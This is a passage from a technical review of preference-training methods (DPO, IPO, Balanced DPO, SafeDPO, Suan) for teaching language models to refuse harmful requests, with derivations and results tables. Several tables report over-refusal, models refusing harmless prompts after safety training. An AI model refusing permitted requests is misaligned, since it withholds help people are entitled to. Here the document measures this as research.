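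For over 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals, so most of the training taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. This is an odd way to teach refusal, but it is a natural result of sampling answers from a model that is already fairly safe.

The models got worse on the training prompts themselves, and by about as much on new ones, so this isn't overfitting in the textbook sense. There was hardly any gap between the two for more prompts of the same kind to close. Repetition can't be the cause either, because training made only one pass over the data. Displacement is therefore a rival explanation of brittle refusals, and a developer who mistook it for overfitting would probably choose the wrong remedy.

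DPO doesn't always make models refuse less, however. Razin and colleagues also trained on "gold" pairs, in which human raters had labelled one answer a refusal and the other a non-refusal. With those pairs, the preferred answers gained probability and refusals didn't drop. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial in which ordinary DPO roughly halved LLaMA-3-8B's harmful response rate on outside prompts. The drop in refusals comes from pairs whose two answers are of the same type. When Razin and colleagues trained separately on pairs of refusals and on pairs of non-refusals, each set reduced refusals, as the full dataset had. The result for non-refusal pairs matters for older collections such as HH-RLHF, in which both answers in a pair may be harmful.

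### Why similar answers do the damage

Razin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a setting small enough to analyse. They showed a model a statement, asked whether it would say such a thing, and ran 100 steps of DPO on that one prompt to make it prefer one single-word answer to another. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

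Those figures are the largest falls between any two steps, so they make the swing look more lasting than it was. "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average after five steps, but by step 25 most of the probability had moved to a lower-case "no" with a leading space. In Gemma-2B, "No" fell by 0.21 at some point but still finished 0.84 above where it started. The toy experiment therefore shows that probability can move to a word of opposite meaning, but not that it will stay there.

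Their explanation starts from the last step of a language model's computation. The model turns the prompt into a list of numbers, its hidden embedding. Each token $z$ has a list of its own, $W_z$, and the inner product of the two lists is the token's score, which determines its probability. Training on a pair of single-token answers moves the hidden embedding in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. The resulting change in each token's score is proportional to

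$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle.$$

For example, suppose each word's list contains only one number, which measures disagreement. "Yes" has −1, "No" has 1 and "Never" has 2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction 1 − 2 = −1. This changes the score of "Never" by −2, that of "No" by −1, and that of "Yes" by +1. The loss falls because "No" has risen relative to "Never", but "Yes" has risen relative to both. The subtraction cancels what the two similar words have in common, and the remaining difference points towards the opposite answer.

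Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, and training also adjusts the tokens' own lists, which works in the preferred answer's favour. Razin and colleagues also simplify by treating each hidden embedding as something training can adjust independently. For answers of more than one token, they derive a score of how similar a given model's representations of the two answers are, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

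$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \langle S_w, S_l \rangle - \lVert S_w \rVert^2,$$

where $S_w$ is the sum of the model's hidden embeddings over the positions of the preferred answer and $S_l$ the same sum for the dispreferred one. If $S_w$ is (3, 1) and $S_l$ is (3, 2), the score is 11 − 10 = 1. If $S_l$ is (0, 3) instead, the score is 3 − 10 = −7. Higher scores mean more similar answers and, according to the theory, more displacement.

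The score is an approximation because it sets many varying coefficients in the underlying formula to 1, but it still predicted displacement very well. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, by CHES score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. Preferred answers always lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and they gained probability in the groups with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement.

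They then filtered the refusal data using a length-adjusted version of the score, because long dispreferred answers tend to score high. Training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the refusal rate, whereas training on the full dataset had lowered it. Adding an SFT term, which directly raises the probability of the safe answer, also prevented the drop but increased refusals less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusals fell again when more were kept.

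Five per cent of the training data is about 18 pairs, fewer than a single batch. The filtered run therefore involved far less training as well as better pairs, and Razin and colleagues didn't compare it with a run on a random 5%. Less training could explain a smaller drop in refusals, but not a rise. In this case at least, 18 suitable pairs worked better than 370 mixed ones, so the problem can't have been a shortage of examples. Razin and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that adding training pairs makes displacement worse.

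Making the two answers more distinct can also cause problems, depending on where the refusal comes from. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two ways of building safety pairs. When a refusal written by a person was paired with the model's own answer, the model refused too much and lost other abilities. The model assigned very low probability to these human-written refusals. Neither side effect appeared when a system prompt was used to make the model write the refusal itself. The report gives no figures for this comparison, but the advice to pair a real non-refusal with a refusal the model wrote itself fits the theory.

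Another account of where the lost probability goes is the "squeezing effect", described in earlier work, in which pushing down one answer moves probability into whichever other answer the model already favours most. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) reproduced it with a three-class classifier in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*. After they trained the classifier to choose class 0, pushing down class 1 also lowered the probability of class 2, and only class 0 gained. Squeezing alone doesn't obviously explain what happened to Gemma and Llama, since the answers those models favoured were mostly refusals. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one training step on one pair also raised the probability of answers that resembled the preferred one in meaning. If lowering an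 answer's probability spreads in the same way, training against one refusal would make other refusals less likely too.

### The theoretical case for overfitting

Displacement doesn't rule out overfitting. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives a good theoretical argument that DPO is prone to overfitting when people's preferences are one-sided, or only look one-sided because few people have given them.

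Under DPO's Bradley–Terry assumption, the probability of a person preferring the safe answer is $p = \sigma(r_w - r_l)$. Solving for the difference gives

$$r_w - r_l = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Let $\pi^*$ be the ideal model whose closed form underlies DPO. Dividing its probability for the unsafe answer by its probability for the safe one, and putting in the difference above, gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

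If 80% of people prefer the safe answer, the last factor is 0.25 when $\beta$ is 1 and about one in a million when $\beta$ is 0.1, so the developer can use $\beta$ to control how far the model moves from the reference model. If everyone prefers the safe answer, however, $p$ is 1, the reward difference is infinite, and the factor is zero for every $\beta$. The pull towards the reference model then has no effect on the ideal solution.

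A small sample can make a divided preference look unanimous. Suppose again that 80% of people prefer the safe answer. Three independent raters will all prefer it about half the time (0.8 cubed is 0.51), while twenty will do so about 1% of the time. A single comparison always gives an observed preference of 0 or 1. DPO then treats that preference as certain, and the loss keeps falling as the model widens the margin between the two answers. Annotators often disagree about which answer is less harmful, as they did for BeaverTails, so DPO will treat many divided preferences as unanimous.

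According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, the older method with a separate reward model overfits less because developers regularise the reward model. This keeps rewards from becoming infinite when preferences are one-sided. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

In this argument, the risk of overfitting depends on the number of comparisons for each pair of answers, not the number of pairs, though the argument is often taken to blame small datasets. In theory, a dataset of 100,000 pairs with one comparison each is as prone to overfitting as a dataset of 100. In practice, a network uses the same weights for all prompts, so similar pairs with opposite labels limit how closely it fits each one. A larger dataset has more such pairs, so more data should help, but only where people disagree. If nearly everyone prefers a refusal over bomb-making instructions, more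 raters will mostly give the same label.

The argument also applies to the end point of unlimited training. A developer who makes one to three passes over the data may stop long before that point.

### A squared loss with a fixed target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) to fix the infinite reward, which comes from the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. IPO replaces this logarithm with $p$ itself, the preference probability, which can't exceed 1.

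The effect is easiest to see with two answers that the reference model gives equal probability, one of which people always prefer. Compare each answer with a random draw from the two. The preferred answer wins three quarters of the time, counting a draw against itself as half a win, and the other wins one quarter. Under the new objective, the best gap between the two answers' changes in log-probability is the difference between these figures divided by $\beta$, which is $1/(2\beta)$. IPO trains the model towards this gap on every pair:

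$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right],$$

where $\Delta(y)$ is again the change in an answer's log-probability since the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5. In the example at the start of this section, the gap was 50, so the IPO loss would be 45 squared, or 2,025, and training would narrow the gap.

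Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO on problems with three or four abstract answers and left tests on language models to later work. In these tests, DPO converged to the same extreme solutions whatever the value of $\beta$, while IPO stayed closer to the reference as $\beta$ increased. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses a variant of IPO for safety training, on the grounds that DPO's unbounded reward can overwhelm the penalty for drift.

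*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO limits the gap between the two answers, but not how far each one moves. If the safe answer's log-probability falls by 5 and the unsafe one's by 10, the IPO loss is zero. So a loss designed to prevent overfitting doesn't necessarily prevent displacement. When Razin and colleagues repeated their single-word experiment with IPO, OLMo-1B's probability for "No" still dropped from 0.88 to 0.01, while "Yes" and "Sure" gained probability. The falls were mostly smaller in the other models, but the researchers had to use a learning rate ten times lower to keep IPO stable, which may partly explain the smaller falls.

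Using the same target for every pair also has drawbacks. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that it weakens training on pairs where the better answer is obvious and strengthens it on pairs where the two answers are close. A fixed target can also be too small. Suppose the reference model gives the unsafe answer a log-probability 8 higher than the safe one. With $\beta = 0.1$, IPO reaches zero loss after reducing that gap by 5, when the unsafe answer is still about 20 times as likely as the safe one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves the general version of this result.

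### Tests of the remedies on safety data

The most useful test so far is by Yang and colleagues, who trained models with DPO and several alternatives on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a 30,000-pair version of that collection. They used two automatic judges to measure harmful response rates on prompts from the same source and on four outside benchmarks. The figures below are plain averages over the judges and benchmarks, and differ slightly from the averages in the paper.

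| Training | LLaMA-3-8B, same source | LLaMA-3-8B, outside | Qwen2.5-7B, same source | Qwen2.5-7B, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 44.9% | 22.7% | 23.9% |
| DPO | 20.5% | 22.0% | 13.9% | 14.5% |
| IPO | 20.2% | 18.6% | 14.7% | 14.0% |
| cDPO (label smoothing) | 30.7% | 31.7% | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| rDPO | 5.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Dr.DPO | 2.4% | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% |

The two judges gave very different rates of harmful answers (87.5% and 23.5% for the untrained LLaMA on HarmBench), so the rankings are more informative than the rates themselves.

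DPO did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar prompts, with results at most 1.5 points worse on the unfamiliar ones. The gap should be clearly larger if overfitting to the training source were the main reason for its harmful answers. IPO improved results on unfamiliar prompts by a little over 3 points for LLaMA and half a point for Qwen. This is roughly what one would expect from a treatment for overfitting, but the benefit is small.

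Label smoothing tests the unbounded-margin argument in another way. It treats every preference label as having a small probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, which changes the loss on a pair to

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is lowest at a margin of about 2.2 and rises beyond it, so label smoothing limits margins much as IPO does. It made both models less safe than ordinary DPO. The variant called rDPO also assumes that some labels are wrong, but it subtracts the second term and rescales the result:

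$$\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

This loss falls without limit as the margin grows, and the pressure to widen it never fades to zero. It rewards large margins more than DPO does, yet training with it cut harmful responses to between 2% and 5%.

cDPO did worse than DPO and rDPO did better, the opposite of what we would expect if unlimited margins were the main cause of brittle refusals. rDPO may have scored higher because it trains the model harder and DPO hadn't gone far enough in these runs. Or it may have scored higher by making the model over-refuse, which the main comparison can't detect because it uses only safety benchmarks. The same doubt applies to Dr.DPO, a variant designed to withstand noisy labels and shifts in the data.

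Yang and colleagues propose a kind of flat-minimum training. Unlike ordinary training, which aims only for a low loss, it aims for a loss that stays low when the weights change slightly, in the hope that such solutions depend less on peculiarities of the data. Each step moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Yang and colleagues restrict the movement to the 1% of neurons most closely aligned with the difference between safe and unsafe answers.

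Their full method brings the average harmful response rate on outside prompts below 1%, but most of that improvement comes from sources other than flatness. Their breakdown shows that the version behind some of the headline figures builds on Dr.DPO, which had already reached 1.5% on LLaMA. Adding flatness to plain DPO lowered LLaMA's rate on outside prompts from 28.8% to 26.3% according to one judge and from 16.9% to 14.1% according to the other. The rate on familiar prompts hardly changed. Applying the same treatment to all the weights helped slightly less, and applying it to random neurons made almost no difference. The improvement is on outside prompts, where a treatment for overfitting ought to work, but it is only 2 or 3 points, on one model.

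Luo and colleagues recommend flat-minimum training for a different reason, to counter displacement. They report that a version needing less computation, which perturbs only the model's output layer, consistently improved DPO on three models. In separate runs with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, flat-minimum training raised the probability of preferred answers and kept the probability of the model's most confident answer from rising. Those runs used question-answering and summarisation data, so they don't show how the method would affect refusals. Because flatness might help against both overfitting and displacement, an improvement from it wouldn't show which problem the model had.

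Early stopping is the oldest remedy of this kind, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention it as a way to limit overfitting in DPO. There appears to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 that isolates its effect in preference training on safety data. Developers usually stop when the loss on held-out pairs stops improving, but the DPO loss can fall while the model refuses less, so such a test would need to track the refusal rate itself. Stopping sooner isn't always safer. Gemma and Llama lost many of their refusals within about a dozen updates, and in the single-word experiment with OLMo-1B, "Yes" was ahead after five steps and had fallen back by step 25.

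## Unequal fit to safe and unsafe answers: the Balanced DPO experiments

Zhao and colleagues say safety training suffers from "severe overfitting", and they look for the cause in the differences between the two answers in a preference pair. A refusal may be short and predictable while a harmful answer is long and detailed, so one may be much easier for a model to fit. They suggest that DPO then fits the easier answer too closely and learns too little about why one answer is better than the other. They call this unequal fit "imbalanced preference comprehension" and propose a modified loss, Balanced DPO, to correct it.

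### Measuring the fit to each answer

"Comprehension" is their name for a statistic, an estimate of the mutual information between a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. This is the amount by which seeing the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about the answer:

$$I(x,y) = H(y) - H(y \mid x).$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. To estimate $H(y \mid x)$, Zhao and colleagues take the model's predicted probabilities for the next token at each of the answer's $L$ positions, compute the entropy of those probabilities, and average:

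$$H(y \mid x) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} P(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log P(v \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ is the model's vocabulary. $H(y)$ is the same average without the prompt. Suppose the model wavers between eight equally likely tokens at each position without the prompt, and between two with it. The entropies are $\log 8 \approx 2.08$ and $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so the mutual information is about 1.39.

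This is a loose measure of how well a model fits an answer. The formula uses only the model's predictions and ignores which token comes next in the answer. If a model assigned high probability to the wrong token at every position, $H(y \mid x)$ would be low and the answer would score as well understood. Zhao and colleagues also write that the model itself generates the preceding context for $H(y)$. If so, that term has little to do with the answer in the dataset, and the comparison between two answers depends mostly on $H(y \mid x)$. True mutual information is an average over prompts and answers and can't be negative, but the estimate for a single pair is negative whenever the prompt makes the model less certain. Zhao and colleagues give no rule for that case.

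They computed the measure for 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, half with harmful prompts and half with harmless ones. For harmful prompts, they used only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, and marked the safe one as preferred. For harmless prompts, they kept the dataset's preferences. With both Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the preferred answer had more information than the rejected one in some pairs and less in others. The safe answer tended to score higher on harmful prompts, which they attribute to cautious answers being more alike than harmful ones. On harmless prompts, the rejected answer tended to score higher, perhaps because weaker answers consist of common phrases.

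### Splitting the data at the median gap

To test whether the inequality does any harm, Zhao and colleagues split the pairs at the median gap between the two answers, with the same mix of harmful and harmless prompts in each half. They then ran ordinary DPO on each half.

Training on the unequal half gave larger reward margins but a less safe model. Mistral scored 1.28 percentage points lower on StrongREJECT, 4 points lower on XSTest's unsafe prompts, and slightly lower on two general tests. Qwen2 showed a similar pattern for safety but hardly any difference in general ability. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models overfit the unequal pairs, because they fit those pairs better but generalised worse.

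The differences in safety are small. StrongREJECT has 313 questions and XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts, so Mistral's differences come to about four answers on StrongREJECT and eight on XSTest. If every answer were independent, the standard error of the difference between two such scores would be roughly 4 points on either test, so chance alone would often produce gaps this large. Because both models answered the same questions, the true standard error may be somewhat lower. A few more random splits of the same data would have shown how much two halves differ by chance.

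The larger margins are also weak evidence of memorisation. Zhao and colleagues describe training for one epoch, a single pass over the data. Training software normally records the margin on each batch before updating the model on it. If that happened here, the margins come from pairs the model hadn't yet trained on, though it may have seen the same prompt in another pair. The curve then resembles a test on held-out pairs from the same source, and a higher curve means that unequal pairs are easier to rank, even when they are new. This would be the opposite of textbook overfitting, though the model could still have learned something that fails on prompts from other sources.

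The halves may also differ in other ways. Pairs with a large gap might contain longer harmful answers, more stock refusals or more of certain categories of harm, and the mislabelled pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF might be more common in one half. Any of these differences could make a model less safe, whatever the gap in information. Matching the halves for answer length and category of harm would better test the effect of the gap.

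The most direct test of overfitting would compare refusal rates on the training prompts, on new PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and on prompts from other sources. Zhao and colleagues report results only for prompts from other sources, so their experiments can't show how much less safe the models were on unfamiliar prompts than on familiar ones. They also can't show whether a small dataset is to blame, because the number of training pairs never varied. It was always 20,000 (10,000 in each half), which is not tiny by the standards of this research.

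### How Balanced DPO weights the answers

Balanced DPO gives the two answers separate weights in the margin:

$$m_B = \beta\left[\lambda_w \Delta(y_w) - \lambda_l \Delta(y_l)\right],$$

$$\lambda_w = \frac{2\,I(x,y_l)^{\alpha}}{I(x,y_w)^{\alpha}+I(x,y_l)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \lambda_l = \frac{2\,I(x,y_w)^{\alpha}}{I(x,y_w)^{\alpha}+I(x,y_l)^{\alpha}}.$$

Each answer's weight increases with the other answer's information, so the answer the model fits better gets the smaller weight. The exponent $\alpha$ controls how strongly the weights respond to the gap in information, and with $\alpha = 0$ both weights are 1, as in ordinary DPO. Suppose the safe answer has information 2, the unsafe one has information 1, and $\alpha$ is 1.5, the value Zhao and colleagues chose. The safe answer's weight, $\lambda_w$, is then $2/(1 + 2^{1.5})$, or about 0.52, and the unsafe answer's weight, $\lambda_l$, is about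 1.48.

On harmful prompts, the safe answer usually has more information, so Balanced DPO mostly weakens the push towards it and strengthens the push away from the unsafe answer. This could worsen likelihood displacement, studied by Razin and colleagues, in which preferred answers become less likely during training. In ordinary DPO, lowering the log-probability of both answers by 10 leaves the margin unchanged. In Balanced DPO, with the weights above and $\beta = 0.1$, the same change raises the margin from zero to about 0.96, so training can lower the loss by making both answers less likely. Zhao and colleagues don't report the probabilities of the safe answers, so it is unclear whether this happened.

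The weights also depart from the theory behind DPO. In DPO's derivation, the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels because the two rewards have equal weight. With unequal weights, $\beta(\lambda_w - \lambda_l)\log Z(x)$ remains. The Balanced DPO loss omits this term, so the method is a practical adjustment to DPO that has to be judged by its results.

Changing the margin also changes how strongly each pair influences the update, which in DPO depends on $\sigma(-m)$. Zhao and colleagues undo this by multiplying the loss on each pair by

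$$\frac{\sigma(-m)}{\sigma(-m_B)},$$

which they treat as a fixed number when they compute the gradient. Suppose again that training has raised the safe answer's log-probability by 5 and lowered the unsafe one's by 15, with $\beta = 0.1$. The ordinary margin is 2 and the balanced one is about 2.48, so the pair's influence would drop from 0.119 to 0.077. The scaling factor, about 1.54, restores it to 0.119. The weights then change only the balance between the two answers. Estimating the information took 0.4 hours for Qwen2, on top of 1.5 hours of training.

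### Results on three models

Zhao and colleagues compared Balanced DPO with ordinary DPO and three variants. Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) drops the reference model and uses each answer's average log-probability per token. Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) also drops the reference model and adds an SFT term that raises the preferred answer's probability. SafeDPO adds a safety margin to DPO. The table gives the percentage of StrongREJECT questions that each model answered safely.

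| Training | Qwen2-7B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.51 | 47.12 | 67.52 |
| CPO | 83.71 | 51.44 | 70.83 |
| SimPO | 78.85 | 61.09 | 73.63 |
| DPO | 84.03 | 70.29 | 78.85 |
| SafeDPO | 86.50 | 72.20 | 80.51 |
| Balanced DPO | 92.01 | 73.48 | 85.62 |

Balanced DPO scored 7.98 points higher than DPO on Qwen2, 3.19 on Mistral and 6.77 on Vicuna. By the same rough calculation as before, the gain is about three standard errors on Qwen2, about two on Vicuna and less than one on Mistral. Balanced DPO also had the best scores on XSTest's unsafe prompts and against two automated jailbreak methods, for all three models. This consistency is better evidence than any single difference, some of which are tiny. Zhao and colleagues ran one of the jailbreak methods on 50 requests, and Balanced DPO beat DPO on Vicuna by a single request.

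SimPO and CPO did poorly and sometimes made models less safe than before training. In the same 50-request test, Mistral's safety score fell from 32% to 20% with CPO and to 12% with SimPO. Zhao and colleagues appear to have used one learning rate per model for every method, so CPO and SimPO may have needed different settings.

The main results do not show how much scores vary across repeated training runs. Zhao and colleagues also chose $\alpha$ by comparing StrongREJECT scores for five values on Qwen2, and the largest gain in the table is on that same model and test. Some of that gain may therefore come from picking the best of five results. The chosen value, 1.5, also helped the other two models, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

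Over-refusal could also explain some of this, but Zhao and colleagues didn't measure it. Scores in mathematics and general knowledge hardly moved, but a model can do well on those and still refuse harmless questions. Their judge model also rated only the safety of each answer, so a useless answer could still pass. In one example they present as a success, a jailbreak asks for instructions for fraud, written as a heist film script. The Balanced DPO model replies that it would not use a fake identity to acquire some land or trust a friend's assurance, although the request mentions neither.

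They also tested the two parts of the method separately on Qwen2:

| Training | StrongREJECT safety score |
|---|---|
| DPO | 84.03 |
| Weights without the scaling factor | 85.30 |
| Scaling factor without the weights | 86.58 |
| Both | 92.01 |

The weights are meant to prevent overfitting, yet on their own they added 1.27 points, or about four answers. The scaling factor alone added 2.55 points, which is odd because it exists to undo a side effect of the weights. If both weights were set to 1 in that run, the factor would also equal 1 and the run would be ordinary DPO, so the 2.55-point difference would be variation between runs. More likely, Zhao and colleagues kept the weights inside the factor and removed them from the margin, which changes how much each pair counts without rebalancing its two answers. Most of the 7.98-point gain appears only when the two parts are combined, which the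 explanation based on overfitting doesn't account for.

### SafeDPO: reordered pairs and a wider margin

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) aims for something stricter, the most helpful model that never gives an unsafe answer. Its training data record which answer in each pair is more helpful and whether each answer is safe. The method sets the reward of every unsafe answer to minus infinity, so any safe answer ranks above any unsafe one, however helpful. It therefore swaps the labels wherever an unsafe answer is labelled more helpful than a safe one.

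This first version kept pairs in which both answers are unsafe. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the later conference paper on the same method, discards these pairs because the model should give neither answer any probability.

SafeDPO then adds a safety margin $\Delta$ to the loss (a fixed number here, unrelated to the log-probability change $\Delta(y)$):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SafeDPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(m - (h_l - h_w)\Delta\right)\right],$$

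where $h$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. The extra term applies only when a pair contains one of each. With $\Delta = 5$, such a pair starts with a gradient weight of $\sigma(5)$, about 0.99, compared with 0.5 in DPO, and its weight falls to 0.5 only when the reward margin reaches 5. SafeDPO thus trains for wider margins, whereas IPO limits them. Kim and colleagues prove that the extra term doesn't change the ideal solution, which already gives unsafe answers zero probability.

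The 2026 version trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 27,000 pairs and tested it on prompts held out from the same dataset. An automatic scoring model rated about 97% of its answers harmless. Tests on XSTest, which is an outside source, also measured over-refusal:

| Training | Safe answers to unsafe prompts | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 14.5% | 0% |
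| The same, with unsafe preferred answers removed | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 81.5% | 4% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from reordering the pairs. SafeDPO was already very safe on the held-out prompts with $\Delta = 0$, and its safety hardly changed for values up to 20. Adding the same $\Delta$ to ordinary DPO didn't produce comparable safety. Removing pairs with an unsafe preferred answer wasn't enough, because that also removes the examples in which a safe answer should beat a more helpful unsafe one. The improvement came with less helpful answers as well as over-refusal. Five human annotators rated SafeDPO's answers far safer than those of the SFT model it started from (0.943 against 0.43), but much less helpful (0.499 against 0.868).

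The comparison by Zhao and colleagues therefore tests only a small part of SafeDPO. Their data already marked the safe answer as preferred for every harmful prompt, so SafeDPO had few or no labels to swap and could differ from DPO mainly through $\Delta$. SafeDPO beat DPO by about 2 points on StrongREJECT for each model, but on Mistral it scored 46.67% against one jailbreak method, compared with 65.25% for DPO.

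Kim and colleagues added $\Delta$ on the intuition that a wider gap would suppress unsafe answers faster. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, call $\Delta$ a heuristic and derive it by subtracting a finite penalty $C$ from the reward of each unsafe answer. Repeating DPO's derivation with this reward gives SafeDPO's loss with $\Delta = C$. In their own method, which gives extra weight to pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer, a penalty of 30 worked best for a model with half a billion parameters, and harmlessness fell once the penalty reached 40. These tests used held-out prompts from the same source as the training data, so they are weak evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar requests.

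### Suan: less training on pairs already ranked correctly

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, design the gradient directly instead of deriving a loss from an ideal solution. They argue that developers rarely train until the model reaches that solution, so the size and direction of each update matter more. Their preference term is

$$\mathcal{L}_P = -\log\sigma\left(\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + \tau\right),$$

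with $\tau = 1$ in their main experiments. It depends on how the model ranks the answers now, and the reference model plays no part in it. Suppose the reference model already gives the safe answer a log-probability 10 higher than the unsafe one. DPO would begin with a gradient weight of 0.5 on that pair, as on every other, while Suan's would be about 0.00002. If the unsafe answer is ahead by 10 instead, Suan's weight is almost 1.

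A second term, multiplied by $\beta$, limits drift from the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = \sum_{y \in \{y_w, y_l\}} \log\cosh\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta(y)\right).$$

The function $\log\cosh$ is zero at zero and grows in both directions, slowly at first and then almost linearly. The term penalises each answer's movement separately. In the earlier example where IPO reached zero loss, the safe answer's log-probability fell by 5 and the unsafe one's by 10. Suan's second term would be about 6.1, or 0.61 after multiplying by $\beta = 0.1$, so the loss still discourages the shared fall. The pull on each answer can't exceed half of $\beta$, which keeps this term from overwhelming the preference term early in training.

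Cherednichenko and Klypa trained eight base models on PKU-SafeRLHF after SFT on Alpaca. The figures below are averages over the eight models, and those for harmful responses are also averaged over four outside benchmarks. The last two columns give the share of harmless prompts the models refused on XSTest and OR-Bench, a large collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

| Training | Harmful response rate | XSTest refusals | OR-Bench refusals |
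|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 41.8% | 4.2% | 1.9% |
| DPO | 6.1% | 25.3% | 31.7% |
| IPO | 26.1% | 7.1% | 4.0% |
| SafeDPO | 3.6% | 17.7% | 20.6% |
| Suan | 11.7% | 7.4% | 4.0% |

Suan gave harmful answers nearly twice as often as DPO but refused far fewer harmless prompts. Whether that is an improvement depends on how a developer weighs harmful answers against needless refusals. Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned Suan on some of the same benchmarks and ran the other methods with their published default settings, so the comparison somewhat favours Suan.

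SafeDPO's low rate of harmful answers doesn't fit the idea that wide margins make refusals brittle, but the rate is hard to interpret because answer quality also fell sharply on several models. Gemma-2's score on one test of helpfulness dropped from 4.37 to 2.13 out of 5. A model that writes poor answers to everything will also give fewer usable harmful ones.

Cherednichenko and Klypa also found that the probability of the preferred answers fell markedly when they trained Gemma-2 with DPO and SafeDPO, whereas Suan largely prevented the fall. Yet DPO reduced Gemma-2's harmful response rate on HarmBench from 42.0% to 6.7%, so most of the lost probability must have gone to other safe answers. This may be because Cherednichenko and Klypa paired safe answers with unsafe ones, whereas Razin and colleagues mostly paired one refusal with another.

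## Harm categories scarce in training: the curriculum experiments

Kumar and colleagues kept the DPO loss but changed the reference model and the order of the training pairs. They also sorted their outside test prompts by harm category and compared the results with each category's share of the training data. This makes their work the most detailed test so far of whether refusals fail on harms that the training data barely cover.

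The curriculum experiments used "abliterated" versions of LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B, with the built-in refusals removed so that the models would have to learn safety from scratch. "From scratch" is probably too strong. According to earlier work cited in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a model can represent a request as harmful internally and still answer it, so an abliterated model may already recognise harmful requests and only need to relearn how to respond to them.

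### An audit of the preference labels

For training data, Kumar and colleagues took 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 single-turn pairs from HH-RLHF, and had GPT-4o-mini classify each answer as safe or unsafe. It labeled 82.2% of the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected answers in HH-RLHF safe. They kept only the pairs in which the preferred answer was safe and the rejected one was unsafe. The resulting dataset, PiKacHHU, has 10,931 pairs, or 11.8% of the original total.

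They describe the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF as "effectively inverted", but their percentages imply something else:

| Preferred answer / dispreferred answer | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safe / unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Unsafe / unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Safe / safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe / safe (inverted) | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Some pairs are inverted. When a user asked for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address, the HH-RLHF annotator preferred "Sure, what's your question?" to a refusal. But inverted pairs are rare, and in both collections more than four fifths of the pairs have two answers of the same type. In the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, one would expect both answers to be safe. Razin and colleagues found that training on pairs with two answers of the same type made models refuse less, so a developer who runs DPO on the raw data risks likelihood displacement even if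 every label is correct. Kumar and colleagues didn't train on the unfiltered pairs for comparison, so their results don't show how much the cleaning helped.

### Ordinary DPO on common and scarce harms

They trained each model on about 7,400 of the cleaned pairs for five passes, with $\beta = 0.1$, and repeated every run with three random seeds. They trained only LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights, and left the original weights fixed.

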